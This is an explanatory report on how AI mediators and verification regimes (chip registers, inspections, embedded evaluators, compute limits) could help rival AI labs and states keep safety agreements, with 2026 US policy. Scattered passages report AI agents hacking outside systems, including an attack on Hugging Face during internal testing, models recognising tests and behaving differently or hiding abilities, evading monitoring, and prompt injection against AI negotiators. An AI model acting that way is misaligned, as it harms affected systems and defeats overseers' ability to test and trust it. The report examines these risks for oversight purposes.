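### Experiments on AI mediators and negotiators

AI has already improved some deals between people. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web address. In about half the pairs, an AI then interviewed each side privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the group without AI. The proposals changed the price in only 2 of the 75 pairs. They mostly added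 terms people had left out, such as a payment date or who would handle the transfer. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people received in the interviews, which the other group didn't have.

Holding the interview after the first deal makes honesty safer. A buyer in a hurry hides the deadline while the price is open, because the seller would hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention it. Laboratories could likewise agree on the length of a pause first and look for ways to improve the agreement later. But some of their secrets would stay sensitive even after signing. If a laboratory revealed how close it was to a breakthrough, that would help its rival decide whether to break the agreement.

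Angry disputes are harder to settle. In an experiment reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played a seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by AI. Talks broke down in 47% of cases with an AI mediator, 58% with an untrained human mediator and 54% with none, differences that chance could easily explain. The AI mediator calmed the sellers and suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. But both kinds of mediator could see what each side had said it wanted, and a mediator between rival laboratories might not have that information.

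Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared AI with professional mediators in preparing 38 students for a dispute between flatmates. Both raised the students' trust and confidence by similar amounts, and the AI's estimates of what the students wanted had 36% less error. But 37% of the AI's messages contained approval or encouragement, about twice the professionals' rate. Students who had talked to the AI afterwards rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important. New instructions cut the share of AI messages containing approval or encouragement to 17%. An AI adviser that told each government its demands were reasonable could make a treaty harder to reach, even if it understood the governments well.

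AI can also bargain for both sides. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much it could sell. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory. When delay was costly, the extra rounds used up 21–34% of the possible gain. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, and the strongest never did.

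*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents following instructions written by 253 people. Agents told to be warm reached more deals but got less out of each one. Prompt injection, which plants instructions in a message to manipulate the AI that reads it, was also effective. An AI mediator that read messages from rival laboratories would have to resist it.

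The ability to make binding promises may matter more than bargaining skill. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six AI models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and told them to maximise their own points. They then added mechanisms that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. The table shows the models' average payoff, where 0% is what they would get if everyone acted selfishly and 100% is what they would get if everyone cooperated.

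| Device | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that makes the moves | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Players in these games can let a mediator move for them, knowing its plan in advance. The mediator does not try to persuade them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can promise to cooperate for both players if both hand over their moves, and to defect for a player who does so alone, which makes handing over safe. In a simulation where users switched to whichever models scored best, payoffs rose to 99–100% with repetition, mediators or contracts, but fell to 2% without any of these.

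These games had known payoffs and perfect enforcement. AI laboratories would have to build their own enforcement, and a mediator would need some control over their computers to act on their behalf.

### Why skilled bargainers can still fail

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that neither good intentions nor great skill guarantees a deal. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender over it, yet they still came close to war. Torges thinks even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to reach a deal.

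More capable AI negotiators may still fail to agree because there may be many good deals and no neutral way to choose between them. Suppose two AI negotiators are dividing a benefit worth 100. One thinks equal shares are fair and refuses anything below 45. The other thinks shares should reflect effort, believes it did more of the work, and refuses anything below 60. Their minimums add up to 105, so they get nothing, although any division that gave each a share would have been better for both. Refusing can be sensible, because a negotiator known to accept anything invites tiny offers. They could try to agree on a rule of fairness first, but each rule favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over that too, a problem Torges describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

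Negotiators may also start from different beliefs. One side may mean a threat that the other considers a bluff, and greater intelligence will not resolve the disagreement if the evidence fits both views. Torges's argument therefore relies on a partial conflict of interest, private information and commitments to refuse certain offers. It does not require bargaining to be expensive or anyone to misunderstand how bad a war would be.

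Some evidence suggests that upbringing and training shape what a negotiator will accept. In experiments where one person offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses, Western students' offers usually average 42–48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. AI models vary too. When Liang and Xu had models negotiate with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Nearly all these negotiations still ended in agreement, which suggests that such differences seldom prevent a deal when the stakes are moderate and nobody makes threats.

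Training can leave an agent unprepared in other ways. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an agent trained only in isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for customers. An agent of the same design avoided that drop when it was trained among rivals, but it then failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data.

Torges wants developers to deal with the problem before their AI systems face it, by testing the systems against each other, agreeing on compatible training or building one system together. Developers cannot yet tell which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to fight over. If that is right, better forecasting has a drawback, because once each side can see who would gain from a rule, they have a reason to argue about it.

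### Whether help would arrive in time

*Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* suggests that AI might transform coordination before it becomes dangerous, because language models are good at collecting scattered information and passing it to the people who need it. The post also suggests that these abilities would not extend to hacking, but the attack on Hugging Face has since shown that they do. One reader replied that people have worked hard on coordination for a very long time, so it may be the last problem to be solved, if it is solved at all.

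80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* argues against waiting for the market to provide coordination tools. Companies will build forecasting tools for traders anyway, but good tools for reaching agreements might arrive only with AGI. With tools for checking promises a few months earlier, developers could settle safety commitments before they build a dangerous system. Optimists add that today's models may already be good enough for much of this work, and that talks between governments involve few people, so the tools need not spread through all of society first. Sceptics point to the internet, which someone in 1980 might have expected to make the world far more cooperative, but which has done both good and harm.

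Some safety researchers hope that mildly superhuman AI will help humanity agree to postpone superintelligence for years, but think it would be reckless to rely on this. The same AI would also generate profits and make people dependent on it, which would make stopping harder. Others are less worried because they think a shorter delay would be enough. If AI could make its successors safe within two years, for example, the diplomacy required would be much less demanding than if it took ten.

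In Hobbhahn's scenario, only six months to three years separate controllable AI from superintelligence. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt AI coordination tools more slowly than businesses. If governments took two years to trust an AI mediator, its help could easily come too late. Building the tools makes sense on either view, but it would be reckless for a company to cite tools that don't exist yet as a reason not to slow down now.

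### Collusion and other harmful uses

A tool that helps laboratories agree on a pause could also help them agree to raise prices or resist regulation. A joint slowdown can look much like a cartel to an outsider, because in both cases competitors secretly agree to produce less. Forethought lists collusion, organised crime and coups among the dangers, and is most concerned about confidential tools. People planning a coup have to find allies without exposing themselves. A mediator that reveals intentions only when everyone shares them would solve that problem for plotters as it does for laboratories. AI that looks for loopholes in constitutions and company charters so that they can be closed could also help people exploit them.

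80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, so AI coordination tools would do more good than harm overall. It recommends wide access to the tools so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. The rarity of malicious people is less reassuring about collusion, because people can collude simply to make a profit.

Wide access may not mean equal access. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings for the company's employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part in December 2025, each with a $100 budget. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not realise they were losing out. A small country that used a cheap model to negotiate could likewise sign a bad treaty without realising it. Paying for a powerful model is not a complete defence,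 since Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's best model did worst as a seller against other companies' models.

Forethought favours designs that mostly help the public, such as open facilitation and automatic checks on institutions. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent people using evidence from a faulty computer system. An automatic check might have exposed the error sooner by comparing the Post Office's public claims with its internal records. But rival laboratories would want a mediator because their information would stay secret. One possible compromise is to keep each laboratory's submissions confidential but publish any resulting agreement, so that regulators can see whether it limits danger or only competition.

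## How promises between rivals can be checked

Even if an AI mediator finds a deal that two laboratories like, each will want to check whether the other is keeping it, which is called *verification*. The smaller the penalty for cheating, the more reliable the checks must be. In the contract that made a lone fast firm pay its careful rival 20, the firm gained 15 from speeding up, before subtracting the payment. If the rival might not notice, the contract works only when the chance of detection times 20 is more than 15, so that chance must exceed 75%. With a payment of 60, it would only need to exceed 25%. Rival states have nobody to collect such a payment, so they usually need better checks than firms do.

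Checking can be enough, without penalties, in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust" when it arises between states. In their model, with evenly matched states and C = 4, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 30% likely to do the same.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly rivals detect a breach. The two firms that threatened to race forever after any breach could cooperate if they valued each round at more than about 36% of the one before, assuming each would notice a breach before the next round. If noticing took four rounds, the figure would be about 77%. Similarly, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even fairly impatient rival states can cooperate if they detect cheating and respond quickly.

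### What an agreement has to make observable

Nobody can check a promise to "develop AI responsibly", so an agreement has to name something outsiders can observe. This could be an input, such as chips, electricity or data centres; an activity, such as a large training run or the use of AI in research; or a result, meaning what a finished model does in tests. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board that covers how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly.

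Inputs such as data centres are the easiest to see because they are physical, but a developer can use the same data centre to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Tests of results assess the danger more directly, but they may come too late if the developer has already used the model internally for months. Monitoring activities reveals trouble earlier, but outsiders can hardly do it without the developer's help.

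Harack and colleagues prefer rules about chips and the creation of models to rules about how people use the models. They cite research suggesting that states make sturdier agreements about the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than about tanks. They estimate that states could already verify a project that pooled their AI resources. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then. In making these estimates, the researchers deliberately chose pessimistic technical assumptions, such as that developers can spread a training run over many small sites, but they also assumed that governments would want a verification system enough to build it.

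Any inspection system faces a trade-off between openness and security, because inspectors see more than the agreement requires. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. Proving that something does not exist is also harder than proving that it does. A state can show that it has an AI ability by using it, but it cannot demonstrate that it has no secret laboratory.

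### From chip registers to whistleblowers

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres and chip factories | What the computers do; small or scattered sites | Little that spies could not find out | Available now |
| Chip register | Chips that are not where their owner says | What the chips do; chips that never entered the register | Where a country's computing power is | Could start soon for new chips |
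| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips and altered equipment on site | Secret sites; much of what runs on the chips | Layout and possible weak points | Possible now, with the host's consent |
| Records of computation | Training runs that break the rules | Work on chips outside the system | Only the verdict, if the security holds | Probably a few years away |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects; research that uses few chips | Teams whose members lie or stay silent | Possibly trade or state secrets | Quick to set up, but unreliable alone |
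| Tests of finished models | Abilities that the model displays | Abilities it hides; models that outsiders never receive | What the model can do | In use, but poor at proving safety |

A state can start checking a rival's promises without the rival's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten methods, including using remote sensing to look for the appearance and heat of data centres, and monitoring power use for signs of large groups of chips. These two methods could expose a country that declares three large sites and builds a fourth.

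**Chip registers.** A register of advanced chips would begin at the factory, since few companies make them. The maker would record each chip and its buyer, and the owner would report where it was and when it moved. Inspectors could then visit a random sample. If 5% of the chips were not at their registered locations, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Inspectors could therefore catch false entries by checking relatively few chips, but this would not uncover chips that were made secretly or bought before the register existed. Harack and colleagues add that the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a register that left them out would be incomplete. Armed forces may also refuse to say where their chips are, for fear of attack.

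**Inspection.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Their plan would require monitoring of any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the approval threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold. A site too small to be monitored could therefore do little that the plan bans, unless someone secretly linked it to many others.

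Inspectors who can see the chips may still not know what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that it is very difficult to classify a computer's work reliably from data about hardware use, even when nobody is hiding anything.

**Records of computation.** The method that Harack and colleagues describe in most detail is meant to let a rival check the work without seeing it:

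1. While a data centre runs, its hardware turns the code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A string does not reveal the data, but altered data would not match it.
2. The rival receives the strings.
3. The developer later sends the real data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built, inspected and secured.
4. The neutral centre checks the data against the strings, so the developer cannot substitute an innocent training run for a forbidden one.
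5. It then runs the rival's tests, for instance to see whether the run stayed within the agreed size. The rival can keep the tests secret too.
6. Only the verdict leaves the centre.

Some leading chips can already produce such strings through "confidential computing", which uses the same kind of protected hardware as the proposed mediator between laboratories. Another approach is to attach new devices to the data centre's network and record all the traffic. Harack and colleagues think that developers might design and install devices outside the chips within several months, whereas new features in the chips would take years. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival might suspect that a new feature had a hidden purpose. Harack and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the cost and difficulty of large-scale network recording are unknown.

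The neutral centre would be a very attractive target for hackers because it would hold both sides' most valuable secrets. AI that is good at hacking increases the risk of a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced cryptographic weaknesses in December without saying which methods are affected, which raises further doubt about the centre's security.

Interviews with staff can reveal work that leaves few physical traces, such as a small team's effort to improve an algorithm. Inspectors might ask researchers what they are working on, compare their answers with the company's declarations, and reward insiders who report violations. Harack and colleagues think such a scheme could start comparatively quickly but would be too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Rivals would also notice that the method works unevenly, because an engineer who reports a secret project might lose their job at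 an American company but might go to prison in an authoritarian state.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a model just before its release can miss important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model may do harm while the company uses it internally. The danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so testing the finished model later would not have stopped them.

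Amodei proposed in September that evaluators be embedded in AI companies, with access like that of employees. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report accidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

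A bank's customers do not need to read its loan files if someone they trust has done so, and the bank does not have to show those files to competitors. Outside evaluators can play a similar role for AI companies. But bank supervisors usually have legal powers, whereas AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators and agreed the terms with them. Supervisors also have established measures, such as how much capital a bank holds. Even then, they may not act on what they find. American supervisors found problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make it fix them in time.

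In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed three things for its embedded evaluators to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access on 15 October, and METR is free to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

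This is much deeper access than METR had for its earlier review of Claude Mythos 5.1. That review relied mainly on what Anthropic told METR, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR could also test the model remotely for 10 business days. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

Redaction remains a weakness because it prevents readers from checking the reasoning themselves. When Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from the November assessment of its research speed, METR had the right to say so and to disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

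A company may accept that a rival is keeping a promise if it trusts the evaluator who checks. An organisation that worked inside two laboratories could confirm that both were keeping a promise without revealing either's secrets to the other. METR is close to that position, because OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors on 16 November. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. A foreign government would also have less reason than a rival company to trust an American nonprofit that works at the companies' invitation.

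Evaluators with good access may still disagree with the company about whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the company had already met it. METR's estimates of the acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, so a treaty that banned a doubling would need to specify how to measure it.

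### Whether limits on computation still work

Limits on training operations are attractive because inspectors can, in principle, verify them from chips and records without judging how dangerous a model is. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such limits are enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He also said that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic used, which shows that they can infer little without access.

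backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation. One such proposal would make algorithmic advances public because only monitored data centres would be large enough to exploit them. If dangerous AI needs less computation than people thought, an unmonitored group might exploit them too.

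The disclosure also makes errors in counting chips more serious. Suppose inspectors account for 950,000 of a country's million advanced chips. At the speed assumed above, the missing 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Inspectors might detect a hidden project of that size because it would use a great deal of electricity, but they could not rule it out from the register alone.

People who still favour limits have several replies. Vladimir Nesov, answering backslashN, pointed out that "most" Claude models does not mean all, and that the strongest may have used more computation. In his view, the important figure is how much computation the dangerous abilities require. Even if better methods cut a model's requirement from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶, that is still far beyond a small group with a few chips, though perhaps not beyond a government.

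A lower limit would also help. Scher and colleagues propose a ban at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Kaplan's figure, but this would cover many more ordinary models. They note that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴. Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, work that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

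Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and let the parties change the limits. This answers the objection in principle, but the agreement would then depend on detecting research, much of which needs far fewer chips than a full training run. Inspectors would have to rely more on interviews and whistleblowers, which are among the least reliable methods.

Others argue that a limit on chips would itself slow research, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still regards computation as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

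(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this lowers the share of Anthropic's acceleration attributed to AI from METR's estimate of 80% to less than 50%. It also strengthens the case for limiting the computing power used in research. Under the formula, a limit that halved the computing power for experiments would slow progress by about 27%. To halve the rate of progress, the limit would have to cut computing power by nearly 80%, if the amount of labour stayed the same.

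Some algorithmic improvements also work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A cap on the size of training runs would deny developers most of that benefit. But Davidson's best guess is that this effect would do little to slow AI that improves its own software, so the effect is only a modest reason to limit computation.

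*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives computation a smaller role, using it to trigger audits of a developer's models, security and management. Crossing the threshold would not prove that a model was dangerous, so a mistaken threshold would do less harm, provided it was low enough to cover the models that matter. A trigger at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

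Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Loss can reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations would miss, so a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it a much better basis for pacing than computation alone.

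Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes:

- **It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training.** OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Developers could cheat.** They could change the training so that the loss looked worse without making the model less capable. Companies normally want good scores, but under a limit they would want bad ones.
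- **It could encourage riskier training.** Companies might move their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent accidents.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations does. But satellites and chip registers cannot provide any of them, so an agreement that used them would depend more on evaluators inside the companies.

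### When dangerous and ordinary systems look alike

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI governance could learn from the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a country's uranium is, and most power stations need far less enrichment than bombs do. But modestly superhuman AI has no equivalent of enrichment, because the same model, running on the same chips, may be able both to repair a bank's software and to break into it.

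Tests of the model do not fully solve this. They can show that a model has an ability, but a model may fail a test only because the test was badly designed or the model did not try. METR could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Developers used to cite tasks their models could not do as evidence of safety, but the models can now do many of those tasks.

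Checking compliance with rules against abilities that many ordinary products share would also be intrusive. Biological weapons pose a similar difficulty because defensive and offensive research look much alike. Harack and colleagues say the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies and perhaps their trade secrets. Inspectors of modestly superhuman AI might have to examine banks, hospitals and software companies.

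When AI is only modestly more capable than humans, verification can be less strict because a rival gains less by cheating. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States might likewise tolerate some hidden AI work if it gave a rival only slightly better software.

Rivals could not tolerate hidden work that soon led to much stronger AI. Nuclear negotiators estimate a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to build a bomb, and use it to decide how often inspectors must visit. If a secret AI project could gain a dangerous lead in three months, a yearly inspection might come nine months too late.

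## Company pledges and national rules

Even if inspectors discover that a company has broken a promise, the company may still gain from breaking it unless it faces consequences. Breaking a pledge damages a company's reputation, while breaking a law can lose it money or the right to sell its product. In 2026 the American government relied mostly on pledges, although it sometimes used other powers to make the pledges hard to refuse.

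### What a pledge can change

In a stag hunt, a believable pledge may be enough to get rivals to cooperate. Cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma because keeping a pledge can leave a firm exposed. In the first worked example, a firm that promised to be careful and kept its word would get a payoff of only 8 if its rival raced, so it has good reason not to promise.

A conditional pledge ("we will if others do") protects a firm from a rival that refuses to sign, but not from one that signs and cheats. Suppose two firms can sign a promise to be careful that takes effect only when both have signed. If one refuses, both race and get 20 each, as they would have without the promise, so signing is safe. If both sign and keep their word, they get 47 each. But either firm can then raise its payoff to 62 by speeding up in secret. A law can also deter this cheating, with a fine of more than 15,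 or more than 30 if inspectors catch only half of all breaches.

Conditional pledges become less likely to take effect as the number of rivals grows. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions if all those at its level have contained the risk. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of doing so, the condition would hold only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single holdout can release everyone else from their pledges, whereas a law binds the holdout too, along with companies founded later. A company also cannot rewrite a law on its own, as Anthropic did in February with its commitment to pause.

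### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

AI companies that privately agree to slow down development risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output, without considering its benefits. If three AI companies agreed to release no new models before June, customers would have fewer products to choose from, as they would under a cartel.

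Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement with each other by saying that racing leads to unsafe models.

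Even a public conditional promise can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons that had told investors it would stop undercutting its rival if the rival did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A promise about safety is different from one about price, but a cautious lawyer might still advise an AI company not to announce that it will delay its model if a competitor does too.

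European Union law explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. But in a decision published in 2000, it let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because customers and the environment would benefit. AI companies could probably defend a shared safety standard on similar grounds more easily than an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI.

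Each company may legally slow down on its own, and American law also protects the right of competitors to lobby the government together. A statute that made every company wait would punish cheats and remove the need for a private agreement. A president's encouragement would not be enough to make such an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and said that tacit approval from officials would not have given them immunity from antitrust law.

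### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, largely avoids this legal problem because its main duties concern how companies check their models, not how fast they build them. Donald Trump signed it with Amodei and five other executives: Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The accord's title is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

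webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
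2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but commits the companies to them whether or not that happens. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

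The fourth layer addresses a real weakness in how companies handle internal safety warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day of the signing *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from safety staff might have taken the warnings more seriously, although its members would still have a duty to the same company.

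The third layer matters most to rivals because it would let an outside auditor confirm that each company was keeping its word. But it does not specify how much the auditor may see, so it falls short of the employee-like access that Amodei wants for evaluators. Microsoft, which also develops advanced models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. A signatory could comply with all four layers while developing AI as fast as before.

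Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as complete. Both readings fit the text, which allows for a law but does not call for one.

### The June executive order

An earlier order by Trump is also voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to set up the following process:

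1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

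The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft, which had a 90-day window, contained the same disclaimer, but this did not reassure every critic. The White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign that draft in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after Sacks telephoned the president. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead.

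Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as a federal response could be, but they acknowledged that a company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. A voluntary review therefore recreates the coordination problem on a small scale, because a company may be willing to wait 30 days only if everyone else does too. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) similarly criticizes the order for providing the basis for a workable system without making it mandatory.

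### How a voluntary scheme came to work like a licence

The fears about licensing were partly right. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning companies in practice need the government's approval to release a model even though no law requires it. Conner explains the reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress.

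On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. In early August it reportedly completed the voluntary framework but refused to publish it. A company that has watched all of these steps will hesitate to release a powerful model without asking the government first, even though no single step amounts to a licence.

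The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains that an agency buying AI can give extra credit to developers that took part in the review, and later make participation a condition of the contract. Federal rules for cloud services followed this path, beginning as guidance, becoming a practical requirement for selling to the government, and eventually entering the law. Contractors pass such demands to their suppliers, so the rules can reach a developer that has never signed a government contract.

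Government purchasing can therefore give a pledge some legal force without a new statute. A contractor that falsely certifies that it meets a requirement may face a lawsuit, while a company that falls short of the accord faces only criticism. A developer can escape this pressure by giving up government business, but few seem likely to do so. Earlier in the year, a contract dispute led the administration to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but other developers had already seen how the government could respond to defiance.

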